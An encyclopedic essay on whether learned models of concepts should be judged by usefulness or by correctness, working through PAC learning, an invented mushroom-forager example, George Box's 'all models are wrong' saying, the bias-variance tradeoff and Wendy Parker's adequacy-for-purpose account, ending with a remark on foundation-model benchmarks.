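# Usefulness and correctness as standards for judging a learned model of a concept

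## What does it mean for a model of a concept to be useful, or correct?

People, animals and machines all learn to sort things into kinds. For example, a child learns to recognize the dogs in a picture book, and a bank's software learns to detect fraudulent payments. A learned model of a concept is whatever the learner has acquired from experience that lets it sort, predict or reason about the things the concept covers.

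Two common standards for judging a learned model of a concept are usefulness, meaning whether it serves the tasks the learner uses it for, and correctness, meaning whether it matches the thing it is about. The two usually agree, so they are easy to confuse, but a model can meet one standard and fail the other. A good deal of argument in statistics, philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence is about how to judge such models. The statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful does not settle the matter in favour of usefulness, though it is often quoted as if it did.

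### The basic terms

A model's target is the thing, process or category it is about. The target of a weather forecaster's model is the atmosphere, and the target of the child's model is the category of dogs. A task is a question to answer or a choice to make, together with a way of scoring the result. The definition includes scoring because without it there is no fact about how well a model did the task.

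A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the learner uses as standing for it, such as a remembered outline of a dog, or a pattern of activity in an artificial neural network that stands for fur. It is hard to say what makes one thing stand for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that if models are not descriptions in words, this question goes beyond how language relates to the world. A representation is veridical when it matches its target in the respects it represents. A black-and-white photograph of a red car is not false about the car's colour, because it does not represent colour.

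Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept is. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from examples, makes do with a thin definition that has the advantage of being exact. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that launched much of the field, counted a concept as learned once the learner has worked out a program for recognising it, without anyone having supplied the program. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the version that is now standard. It starts from a set X of all possible cases, say all mushrooms. A concept is a rule f that gives every case in X either a 1 (the case falls under the concept) or a 0. The learner sees some cases with their true labels and comes up with a rule of its own, h, called the hypothesis. Finally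 there is a probability distribution D over the cases, which describes how often each sort of case turns up where the learner is. The error of the learned rule is then

error(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x), for a case x drawn from D.

The error depends heavily on D. A mistake about a case that never occurs adds nothing to the error, and the same h and f can have an error near zero under one distribution and a large error under another. Servedio gives the example of an animal that learns which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be no use.

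In this theory, a learner succeeds if, with high probability, its rule has a small error. A small error is allowed because getting every case right might require the learner to see every rare oddity in X first. Success need only be probable because an unlucky learner may draw an unrepresentative sample. The theory is therefore called "probably approximately correct" learning. Even in this mathematical theory, a learner doesn't have to find the true rule, only one that will predict well on further cases from the same source.

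The definition also assumes that there is a true rule and that it answers yes or no. This is reasonable enough for "poisonous" but less so for "tall" or "weed". Kearns and Schapire's *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* relaxes the definition by letting each case have a probability of counting as an example. One can read this probability as the degree to which the case exemplifies the concept.

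### A rule about mushrooms

Suppose a forager has learned from years in one forest that pale-capped mushrooms are poisonous. The forager refuses every pale-capped mushroom and eats every dark-capped one, then moves to another forest and does the same there. The example would work equally well with a phone app that had learned the same rule from photographs. The invented figures below show how many of each kind there are among 1,000 mushrooms.

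| Per 1,000 mushrooms | Home forest | New forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pale cap, poisonous | 196 | 60 |
| Pale cap, edible | 4 | 240 |
| Dark cap, poisonous | 6 | 110 |
| Dark cap, edible | 794 | 590 |
| Wrong answers under the rule | 10 (1%) | 350 (35%) |

At home the rule misclassifies four edible pale mushrooms and six poisonous dark ones, an error of 1 per cent. In the new forest its error is 35 per cent. The rule and the concept of a poisonous mushroom are the same in both places; only D has changed. A change like this, between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on, is called distribution shift.

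Error alone doesn't measure how useful a rule is, because it counts all mistakes equally, and eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than refusing an edible one. Suppose the forager loses 1 point for each edible mushroom refused and 100 for each poisonous one eaten. At home, the total penalty for following the rule is 4 + 600 = 604 points per thousand mushrooms. The penalty would be 798 for refusing every mushroom and 20,200 for eating every mushroom, so the rule is worth following. In the new forest, the penalty for following the rule is 240 + 11,000 = 11,240 points, compared with 830 for refusing every mushroom, so the forager would do better to refuse them all.

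Changing how mistakes are scored can change which rule is more useful, even in the original setting. If one poisoning counts for more than about 132 wasted mushrooms, refusing every mushroom scores better than a rule that is right 99 times in 100. Valiant's original definition of learning allowed the learned rule to miss a small fraction of the genuine examples but never to accept a false one. A cautious forager would want the same from a rule for "edible". A model's usefulness therefore depends on the task and the circumstances, which is roughly what philosophers of science mean by a model's adequacy for purpose.

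### Three senses of "correct"

Whether the forager's rule is correct depends on which of three things the question means.

"Correct" may mean that the rule gives the right answers on the cases it is applied to. The error in learning theory measures correctness in this sense, which comes in degrees. The forager's rule, for example, is 99 per cent correct at home.

It may mean that the rule gives the right answer in every case, so that h(x) = f(x) for every x in X. One counterexample is enough for a rule to fail this standard, and the home forest alone has ten. Even if every pale cap in the home forest were poisonous and every dark cap safe, the rule would still fail because of mushrooms growing somewhere the forager had never been, and the forager could not learn this from experience. The standard also depends on what X includes, which somebody has to decide. It could be only the mushrooms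 that exist now, or any that might exist.

Or it may mean that the rule gives right answers for the right reasons. Suppose a second forager goes by smell, and every poisonous mushroom anywhere smells bitter when fresh, while no edible one does. This forager sorts every fresh mushroom correctly, but believes that the smell is the poison, and so concludes that a poisonous mushroom becomes safe after a few days on a windowsill, once the smell has gone. In fact the toxin is still there. The mistake doesn't affect how the forager sorts fresh mushrooms, but it matters a lot when the question is how to make a poisonous one safe.

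The learning-theory definition of error cannot capture that mistake because it compares only answers. Two rules that give the same answers have the same error, even if they reach those answers in different ways.

Being right for the right reasons is different, at least by definition, from being right on a wide enough range of cases. A huge list with an entry for every mushroom, fresh or aired, would give the same answers as a model that accounts for toxins, but it would contain no account of them. One could still object that aired mushrooms are simply more cases. As a point about evidence this seems largely right, because a person's reasons show in how they answer further questions.

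A model that satisfies one of the three senses does not always satisfy the one before it. A chemist who tests mushrooms for the toxin itself judges them for the right reasons, but with a kit that gives the wrong result 2 per cent of the time. The forager who looks at caps has a lower error rate in the home forest.

### What George Box wrote

Box (1919–2013) was a British-born statistician who spent much of his career in Wisconsin. He developed the famous sentence over about a decade, and its context affects its meaning.

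Rick Wicklin traced the wording of the saying in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), written for SAS. Box's 1976 article "Science and Statistics" contains only the first half, which appears twice, each time as the premise for advice. Since all models are wrong, Box wrote, the scientist "cannot obtain a 'correct' one by excessive elaboration" and should look for an economical description instead. He also advised scientists to watch for whatever is "importantly wrong" in a model rather than worry about small errors. In nature, he wrote, "there never was a normal distribution, there never was a straight line", but by assuming them a statistician can often get results that match the real world closely enough to use.

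The forager's two kinds of mistake differ in the same way as the mistakes about mice and tigers, so a rule that is wrong a fifth of the time can be useful when one that is wrong about 1 per cent of the time is not. If all 200 pale mushrooms at home were edible, the rule would be wrong about 206 mushrooms in 1,000, but it would still be useful, because following it would lose 800 points and refusing everything would lose 994. If instead the original figures were changed only so that eight of the dark caps were poisonous rather than six, the rule would be wrong about only 12 mushrooms in 1,000, but following it would lose 804 points and refusing everything would lose 796.

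The full saying first appeared as a section heading in a paper that Box presented at a conference in 1978 and published in 1979. Fricker and Woodall (2016), in their *"In Response" Letter to Significance*, quoted the text after the heading from a version of that paper. Box wrote that it would be remarkable if a simple model could represent any real system exactly, but that "cunningly chosen parsimonious models often do provide remarkably useful approximations". Fricker and Woodall observe that Box was discussing simple models there, although people now apply the saying to all models. They also found a similar, earlier remark by Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, who in 1939 called any model of a molecule an "incomplete though useful picture".

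Box's example in the 1979 paper was the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules), the law is PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. Box commented that no real gas obeys the law exactly, but that it is often a useful approximation. He added that its structure is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave.

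The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as exerting no forces on one another and taking up no room. Both are idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that make a model easier to work with. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) contrasts the law with the van der Waals equation, (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, in which a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. The van der Waals equation also has well-known inaccuracies, but it matches the behaviour of real gases more closely.

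The idealisations matter more when the gas is packed more tightly. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre vessel, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, with textbook values for its two constants, give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In a one-litre vessel, the ideal law gives about 24.9 bar and the van der Waals equation about 22.4, a gap of 11 per cent.

Box's word "informative" fits the gas law but not the forager's rule, because only the gas law has a physical explanation behind it. The law began as a summary of experiments, starting with Robert Boyle's in the 1660s, as the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Empirical Math Model* (2013) recounts. Physicists later showed that it follows from Newton's laws of motion applied to a large number of molecules. According to *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), this result both raises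 confidence in the law and adds to what it can explain. The gas law is never exactly right, so it fails the strict standard of right answers on all cases, but it is partly right for the right reasons. Someone who knows the derivation also knows roughly where the law becomes unreliable, which is where the molecules are so crowded that their size and attraction begin to matter. The forager gets no such warning, because nothing in "pale cap means poisonous" connects caps with poison.

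The third text is the 1987 textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper, *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces*. The saying appears on page 424, where Box and Draper defend using a polynomial to stand in for an unknown curve. The book is also credited with a less famous version, a practical question about models: "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". Wicklin could not find that sentence in the book, but two collections of quotations, WIST and Today in Science History, place it on page 74, so it is probably genuine. The question is more helpful than the saying because we can try to answer it. For the forager at home, with poisonings at 100 points, the answer was eight poisonous dark caps in a thousand, which an overall percentage of errors could not have told us.

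### What the remark does and does not claim

Box's argument that models are not true depends on a strict reading of "truth". He wrote in 1979, "If 'truth' is to be the 'whole truth' the answer must be 'No'." Every model leaves things out, so none is the whole truth about its target, but a model can still be true of some features of the target and very nearly true of others.

Even if all models are wrong, some are less wrong than others. *On the Nature of Science* illustrates this with the number π. No finite string of digits equals π exactly, but 3 is too small by less than 5 per cent and 3.14 by only about 0.05 per cent. Similarly, the Earth is not exactly a sphere, but a sphere is a much more accurate model of it than a flat surface.

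Truth still matters when we judge a model by its usefulness. Hand (2014), in *Wonderful Examples, but Let's not Close Our Eyes*, quotes Box with approval but insists that the ultimate aim of statistical work is to say something about the reality under study, and that mathematical elegance must not displace this aim. *Models and Simulations in Material Science* (2013) describes a good model as a balance between being useful and not being too wrong, meaning too different from reality. It also points out that nobody can measure the difference between a model and its target directly; we can only compare models with data and with each other. The table of mushrooms avoids this problem because the forest is invented, so we know exactly how many of its dark caps are poisonous. A real forager has to estimate the number with another model, which may itself be importantly wrong.

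The statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that it does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong, since the word "model" already implies simplification and idealisation. Nobody should expect a few formulas to describe a biological or social system exactly. For Cox, the skilled part of the work is building an idealised representation that captures the system's important and stable aspects.

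The writer Alfred Korzybski made a related point in the 1930s with the slogan that a map is not the territory. He added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. J. Michael Steele, another statistician critical of Box's remark, also used the example of a map. He argued that a street map is wrong if it shows a one-way street running the wrong way, but not just because it leaves out some of physical reality.

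This works well for omissions but less well for idealisations. The ideal gas law sets the size of molecules to zero, which is false, whereas a street map just leaves out trees. So the word "wrong" can apply even to a model that everyone admires. Cox does seem right that the slogan alone gives a modeller no guidance on what to do next. Box may well have agreed, since he attached advice to it both times he used it in 1976.

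Other critics reverse Box's slogan. Thad Tarpey did so in the title of a 2009 talk, whose abstract appears in *all models are right most are useless* (2012), on Andrew Gelman's blog. Tarpey regarded a model as a means of extracting information from data, and promised examples of "correct models that are not true models". Sumpter (2026) goes further in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*: "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful." The argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can make sense of another person's beliefs only by taking most of them to be true of a world we share. Sumpter extends this to models, arguing that data and other analysts have already corrected any model in serious use, so its usefulness measures how far it agrees with the world. Sumpter keeps Box's advice about important errors and his warning against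 endless elaboration, and rejects only the idea that models are always wrong.

This argument is plausible as an account of being right on the cases met. The forager's rule is useful at home because it is right in 99 per cent of cases there. But the argument doesn't show that the rule will be right about cases from elsewhere, or that it is right for the right reasons. A village of foragers could check the rule against one another's experience and the home forest for generations, find it sound every time, and still fall ill within a day of moving.

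## Is usefulness a different standard from accuracy?

Making a model truer can make it less useful. Statisticians have a short proof that a model that ignores a real cause can predict better than one that includes it, even when a learner fits both to the same data. This contradicts Sumpter's argument that a model's usefulness simply measures how far it agrees with the world.

### A false model that predicts better than the true one

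Suppose the amount of toxin in a mushroom, y, depends on the mushroom's age, x₁, and on the dampness of the soil, x₂, according to the rule

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise.

The noise stands for everything else that affects the toxin. Its average is zero, and its variance, or average square, is s². A forager has measured n mushrooms and wants to predict the toxin in others like them. To keep the algebra short, we assume that age and dampness are uncorrelated, and we measure every quantity from its known average, in units that give x₁ and x₂ an average square of 1.

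The forager could fit a model with the true form by including both inputs and estimating b₁ and b₂ by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the total squared error on the measured mushrooms. Or the forager could leave out dampness and estimate only b₁, but that model has a false form because it implies that dampness makes no difference.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, divides the average squared error of such predictions into three parts. The first is s², which comes from noise that no model can remove. The second is the square of the bias, where bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The third is estimation variance, which comes from estimating the model's coefficients from a limited sample.

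A coefficient estimated from n examples has a variance of s²/n. Since each input has an average square of 1, every estimated coefficient adds s²/n to the average error of the predictions. The model with the true form has two coefficients to estimate and no bias. The model with the false form has only one to estimate, but each of its predictions misses the term b₂x₂, whose average square is b₂². The totals are therefore

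true form: s² + 2s²/n

false form: s² + b₂² + s²/n.

Leaving out dampness adds b₂² to the average error, and estimating its effect adds s²/n. The false form therefore predicts better when n is smaller than s²/b₂². With b₂ = 0.2 and s = 1, the two forms predict equally well at 25 mushrooms. The table gives each model's average error beyond the unavoidable noise.

| Mushrooms measured | True form | False form |
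|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.1025 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Leaving out dampness adds 0.04 to the expected squared error whether the forager has 16 mushrooms or 100. Estimating its effect adds 0.0625 with 16 mushrooms but only 0.01 with 100. Sixteen mushrooms are too few to estimate so small an effect well. The typical error in the estimate of b₂ is 0.25, which is more than b₂ itself. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one in five samples of 16 will give the estimate the wrong sign, and the forager will conclude that damp soil makes mushrooms safer.

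Shmueli generalizes the result to any number of omitted inputs. A false, simpler model is more likely to predict better than the true one when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is small, or the inputs are correlated. Correlation helps the simpler model because the input it keeps carries some information about the one it leaves out. If age and dampness had a correlation of 0.8, the break-even point in the example would rise from 25 mushrooms to about 69.

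If the forager knew the exact values of b₁ and b₂, the true model would have no extra error and nothing could beat it. But the forager has to fit either model to only 16 mushrooms, so both fitted models are wrong. On average, the one with the false form gives answers closer to those of the true rule, so it is more correct in its answers but less correct about what affects the toxin. That would matter to a landowner who wanted to know whether draining the soil would make the mushrooms safer, because the false model implies that draining would do nothing.

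Shmueli identifies the treatment of bias and variance as one source of the difference between explaining and predicting. Researchers who want to test a causal theory try to keep bias low, so that the model matches the theory. Researchers who want good predictions try to minimize the sum of squared bias and variance, and will accept some bias to reduce variance. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions and says every model has some of each, but researchers often take one as a measure of the other. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction. Only seven of these had built or tested a predictive model properly.

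Which model is more useful depends on whether the forager has measured 16 mushrooms or 100, even though the mushrooms and the two forms of model are the same in both cases. It also depends on what the forager already knows. A forager who has learned the value of b₂ from someone else's much larger study doesn't need to estimate it, and should include dampness however few mushrooms they have measured.

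### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker bases her general account of model evaluation on this kind of dependence. *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2020) starts from a 1994 paper in *Science*, in which Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a computer simulation of a natural system, and that a good fit with observations can only partly confirm it. Parker thinks that even talk of confirming a model goes too far. Modellers usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so they already know that the model as a whole isn't true. Someone who thinks the data have confirmed a model in general may also trust results that its idealisations make unreliable. Parker proposes testing a narrower hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

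Parker defines a purpose as a goal, such as predicting how hurricanes will develop or finding the source of a pollutant in a river. A purpose can include a condition on how the user reaches the goal. For example, a forecaster might want to predict an event correctly and for roughly the right reasons, by taking account of the main factors that cause it. Lusk and Elliott (2022) build on this idea in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, arguing that scientific assessment should also consider goals that philosophers have traditionally classed as unrelated to knowledge.

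Parker defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose in a context, meaning a type of use, if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the correct conclusion. The model was adequate in that instance, even if scientists using it the same way to study other climate changes would often go wrong. Adequacy in a context requires more than a single success. Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. It is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual method in their usual conditions, would very probably be right about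 whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The required probability depends partly on the stakes.

Parker doubts that a model could succeed by luck across a whole type of use, though it may do so in one instance. Adequacy in a context also depends on what would happen if people used the model in that way, so a model can be adequate even if no one ever uses it.

A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but many purposes allow for degrees of success. Parker uses the term "fitness" for these cases. If the purpose is to teach geography to high-school students, any reasonable gain in knowledge may count as success, and a model that reliably produces a larger gain is fitter for the purpose.

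Parker's central claim is that an adequate model must suit not only its target but also its user, the user's method of applying it, the background circumstances and the purpose. Parker gives examples of how a model can fail on each count. Vibrations in a building may disrupt a delicate physical model in a teacher's demonstration. A set of equations may be very accurate but so complicated that its users cannot pick out the explanation they need. An idealisation in a weather model may magnify the errors that forecasters typically make when they estimate the starting conditions. With a better way of estimating those conditions, the same model might forecast well.

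The weather example shows that the best way to represent the target depends on the users and methods, so a modeller cannot work out the representation first and consider them afterwards. The same is true of the mushroom calculation, where the purpose is to predict toxin, the method is least squares, and the number of measured mushrooms is one of the circumstances. Changing that number from 16 to 100 changes which form the forager should use.

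Parker also discusses a 2014 study in which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues assessed a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They wanted to compare water policies up to the end of the century without knowing how much the climate will change. The model had to be accurate enough about floods, droughts and their effects. It also had to run fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme, so a more accurate model that took a month to run would have been of little use to them. Haasnoot and colleagues praised the model for being transparent and easy to adapt, which would help them explore options with the people affected.

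### Testing for adequacy

A modeller can assess a model's accuracy one part at a time. This works less well for adequacy, because errors in different parts can cancel out. Suppose that in an average month a river basin gets 50 mm of rain and loses 20 mm to evaporation, leaving 30 mm to run into the river. A model that puts rain at 60 mm and evaporation at 30 mm gets both wrong but still gives the right amount for the river. Parker argues that an error in one component counts against a model's adequacy only if nothing compensates for it, either elsewhere in the model or outside it. Weather services, for example, routinely correct their models' output for known biases.

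An evaluator therefore cannot tell from adequacy alone how well each part of the model should fit the observations. The river model's figure for rain should be close to the measured one if the model works because all its errors are small, but well off if it works because large errors cancel. The evaluator needs some idea of why the model is adequate before they can learn much from comparing the two figures.

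Sometimes a user can test adequacy directly. The operator of a wind farm can compare a sample of a model's forecasts with the power the turbines produced. But testing a model of how radioactive material spreads after a nuclear accident this way would require an accident, and a climate projection can't be tested this way if the emissions it assumes never happen. In such cases scientists test the model on something similar, such as the spread of another material in another place. Parker warns that good results may then provide only weak support for the model's adequacy. For example, a model that did well at a flat test site may do worse on the hilly land around a reactor, where the spread is harder to predict.

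Parker considers an objection based on the difficulty of such tests. Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that we often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change within a given margin of error, and that we should ask only whether its results are real possibilities, roughly those we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that showing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. This seems right, though a model that achieves only this purpose is not enough for a planner who needs a prediction.

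Another objection is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation and have no further purpose. Parker answers that accurate representation can be the purpose. This is a fair answer, but it means that the dispute over whether to judge a model by its usefulness or its correctness can continue as a dispute over which purpose to have. Parker's view still has some content, because it implies that an accurate model isn't guaranteed to serve any other purpose.

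Critics might also object that the view blames a model for other people's failings, since it can call a superb model inadequate because its users are confused. Parker replies that the verdict applies only to those users in that context, and that the best remedy may be to train them or improve their method. Another worry is that accuracy will be all that matters once computers are fast enough. Parker agrees that highly accurate models serve many purposes, but argues that human understanding will still be limited after computers overcome their current limits.

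### Data, minds and concepts

The standard applies to data too. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) discusses data models, which are datasets, graphs and similar things that people produce by processing other data. In one of its examples, a rain gauge reads 35 mm, which is too low because wind has blown some of the rain past the gauge. A meteorologist corrects the reading for wind and gets 41 mm, which is slightly too high. Both numbers are wrong, but a meteorologist who knows the direction of each error can use the low one to show that more than 10 mm fell and the high one to show that less than 100 mm did.

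Usefulness also depends on the user's resources. Suppose a year of rain gauge readings gives a total within 8 per cent of the true rainfall. The readings are good enough for someone who needs to be within 10 per cent, but not for someone who needs to be within 5 per cent. If the second person has wind records and a reliable formula for correcting the readings, the readings may still be adequate.

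Bokulich and Parker also describe a reconstruction of global temperature over the past 11,300 years, which Shaun Marcott and colleagues made from records at 73 sites. The researchers wanted to know how unusual recent temperatures are. Their records were too coarse to show short swings in temperature, and missing past warm spells would make the present look more exceptional than it is. They therefore ran their method on artificial data that contained such swings, to see how many it would miss, and adjusted their result. The unadjusted reconstruction implied that recent temperatures were warmer than about 82 per cent of the period, and the adjusted one implied about 72 per cent. If the researchers had been asking a different question, they might have worked on a different flaw in the data.

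Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, extends adequacy for purpose from scientific models to mental models. On a traditional view in philosophy, a thought is about dogs because it contains a mental symbol that refers to dogs, and it is true or false depending on what dogs are like. Pesonen objects that psychologists have found nothing so fixed, since what people know about a category varies between people and situations and changes as they learn. Pesonen proposes that a mental model represents something by letting a person draw inferences about it for some purpose. On this account, accuracy may help make a model adequate, but a model can represent its target without being accurate.

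Physical models already work like this. Someone explaining the geography of Lithuania at dinner can use a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to stand for Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. During that conversation, the pepper mill really does represent Kaunas, because the speaker has said so and the listeners can use it to work out which city lies between the other two.

Pesonen acknowledges a gap in the analogy. The speaker at dinner decides what the pepper mill stands for, but deciding takes thought, so it can't be what first gives thoughts their content. Pesonen explains that content through action instead. Drawing on research by the neuroscientist Etienne Koechlin and others, Pesonen describes a brain that picks a model to suit the situation, uses it to predict the results of actions, and tracks how reliable the predictions are. If they keep failing, the brain switches to another model or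 builds a new one from parts of old ones. What a model is about depends on the activity in which the person acquired it and now uses it.

On this account, concepts are stores of knowledge that people use to build such models. When a party guest jumps into the swimming pool fully clothed, the concept of drunkenness helps the other guests explain what happened and predict what the jumper might do next. According to Pesonen, we learn categories to capture regularities that matter in practice, and we do not need to find the essence of anything.

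A learner therefore never gets to compare a model with the world itself, and finds out only that something expected did not happen. The forager who believes that a mushroom's bitter smell is its poison could sort fresh mushrooms for decades without a failed prediction. The model can still be inadequate before it fails. Under Parker's definition, adequacy in a context depends on what would happen, so the model is already inadequate for making a poisonous mushroom safe, even if no one has yet left one on a windowsill and seen the prediction fail.

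### James and van Fraassen

Some earlier philosophers tied truth more closely to usefulness than Parker does. In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described the true as what is expedient in our way of thinking, in the long run and on the whole. Critics such as Bertrand Russell answered that a false belief can be useful. James's qualification "in the long run and on the whole" handles the easy cases, in which a comforting belief leads to trouble later. But his account ties truth so closely to success that it is awkward to call a belief both false and thoroughly useful. Parker does not redefine truth, and so can easily call a model both false and adequate.

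Bas van Fraassen also did not redefine truth, but argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, not necessarily wholly true. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, and a scientist can accept a theory of electrons on that basis without believing that electrons exist.

Empirical adequacy is quite different from adequacy for purpose, despite the similar name. It covers everything observable, past and future, including things nobody will ever observe, and its definition does not involve users or purposes. The ideal gas law is not empirically adequate, but it is adequate for many jobs in engineering. Shmueli mentions a more extreme case, in which navigators kept using Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

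Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, ask why an acceptable theory must get the facts right at all, whether or not those facts are observable. They argue that we also expect good theories to help us understand and manage the world.

Suppose a scientist graphs the growth of the deer population in Princeton, and a theory fits the graph. Van Fraassen later claimed that, for this scientist, asking whether the theory fits the graph is the same as asking whether it fits the deer, since the graph is how the scientist represents the deer. Bokulich and Parker reject this. Scientists routinely distinguish their data from the world, for instance when they add error bars to a graph, and they put a lot of work into correcting the data. The distinction also matters for usefulness, because if a park manager uses the graph to set a hunting limit, the result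 will depend on how many deer there actually are.

### Is a useful model just accurate where it matters?

Many readers of Parker will suspect that usefulness is just a kind of accuracy. Perhaps a useful model is one that is accurate enough in the respects that matter for its purpose, as a street map is.

In *Models, representation, and idealization*, Jesús Zamora Bonilla agrees that models are tools for drawing inferences, but holds that anyone who uses one is conjecturing that the world is similar enough to it in the relevant ways. The model's success is evidence for that conjecture. The model's false parts don't count against the conjecture, because nobody claimed that the world was like the model in every respect. Scientists can also settle for less truth and still care about it, just as a research team might buy a cheap calculator that makes more mistakes than an expensive one and still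 want correct sums.

Some cases that seem to count against accuracy fit this view well. Bokulich and Parker describe a scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid impact killed off the dinosaurs, and so needs to know whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. A dating method that put both events several million years too early would still work if it shifted both by the same amount, because the scientist only needs the gap between the dates to be accurate.

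The view is hard to assess, though, if "the relevant respects" means whichever respects turned out to make the model succeed, because then no useful model could be a counterexample. To make a definite claim, the defender must be able to name the relevant respects beforehand, from the purpose alone. This is easy in the dinosaur case but not in some others.

Suppose a meteorologist wants to rank the days of a month from wettest to driest. Bokulich and Parker point out that the rain gauge readings may give the wrong order, because some of the wet days were also windy, and may still be adequate for a meteorologist who can correct for wind. The data are then inaccurate about the order of the days, which is what matters for the purpose. A defender of accuracy can reply that the readings and the correction together give an accurate ranking. That is true, but the defender has then conceded Parker's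 main point, that the quality of the data depends on the method and the user as well as on how well the data match the rain.

The mushroom calculation raises a different difficulty. Dampness affects the toxin that the forager wants to predict, yet with only 16 mushrooms to learn from, the forager predicts better using a model that is wrong about dampness. A street map, by contrast, is useful despite leaving out trees, or at most because the page is less cluttered without them. The defender can still correctly say that the mushroom model's predictions are more accurate, but that explains very little about why the model is useful for predicting. The more interesting claim was that a model has to match the relevant parts of the world in order to predict well, and in this case a mismatch improves the predictions.

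Accuracy isn't always enough, either. The Rhine delta model had to be fast, and equations that nobody can follow don't explain anything. Philosophers who emphasise features like speed and clarity often describe models as artefacts, or tools, and some see this as conflicting with the idea that models represent things. In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) looks for a way to combine the two ideas. They don't seem to conflict, since a thermometer is a tool and also indicates the temperature.

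Zamora Bonilla's view is strongest when a model succeeds repeatedly in varied conditions. One correct answer can be luck, but the obvious explanation for a long and varied run of them is that the model has got something right. Parker accepts this, and suggests that a reliable storm surge model is probably reliable in part because it represents the physics of surges accurately enough. Pesonen, who denies that representation requires accuracy, also admits that in practice a model could hardly support many correct and interesting inferences without capturing something important about its target. So usefulness is evidence of accuracy, and stronger evidence the wider the range of uses, but it is poor evidence about which parts of the model are accurate. In the river basin example, the model would be right about the river month after month while being wrong about evaporation by half.

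### When nobody knows who the user will be

Judging a model by its purpose requires knowing the purpose. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, against Bokulich and Parker, that this requirement can be a serious problem when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic material from communities of microbes such as those in the human gut.

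This problem could arise when a laboratory measures the microbes in a sample. The laboratory reads fragments of genetic material, and software turns them into a table of which microbes were present and in what amounts. Someone has to decide whether to discard very rare fragments as probable errors. Discarding them might suit a researcher who wants to compare the most common microbes in two groups of patients, but make the table useless to one looking for a rare pathogen. If the laboratory doesn't know which researcher will use the table, it can't judge whether the table is adequate.

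Bokulich and Parker could reply that the later user can do the evaluating. In one of their examples, engineers installed gyroscopes and accelerometers on the Mars rover Curiosity to help it navigate and keep its balance. Kevin Lewis and colleagues later reprocessed the readings to measure how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp, a mountain inside a crater. They concluded that the rock underneath was too porous ever to have lain beneath five kilometres of sediment, which was evidence against the theory that sediment had once filled the crater to the mountain's height. The engineers did not need to foresee this use, because Lewis's team knew how the instruments worked and what could interfere with them, and so could judge for themselves whether the data were good enough.

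Bokulich and Parker therefore recommend that a dataset come with a record of its history, including why people first collected it and how they have processed it since. Many users don't have such a record. *A cost and community perspective on the barriers to microbiome data reuse* (2025), a survey of over 700 microbiome researchers, found that difficulties with processing and with metadata, the information that describes a dataset, impeded many of them. Wallis's challenge is strongest when the laboratory makes the table, but it keeps some force later if no one wrote down what the laboratory did.

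Bokulich and Parker themselves expect highly accurate and detailed data to be adequate for a broad range of purposes. If so, accuracy is a good standard for a maker who can't know the purpose, even if everyone ultimately wants usefulness. But it doesn't settle every decision. Discarding the rare fragments removes both true and false entries from the table, so neither keeping nor discarding them makes the table more accurate in every respect.

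The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models* describes general-purpose AI models, or foundation models, as designed to produce a wide variety of outputs and capable of a range of possible tasks. Their developers can't list everyone who will use them or what those people will want, so on Parker's view, "Is it a good model?" is an incomplete question. Developers and researchers usually answer it with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), a study of papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing, found that evaluations often covered only a narrow range of predictive behaviour, outside any context of use. A benchmark directly tests whether a model is adequate for answering similar questions asked in the same way. It tests adequacy for any other use only indirectly.

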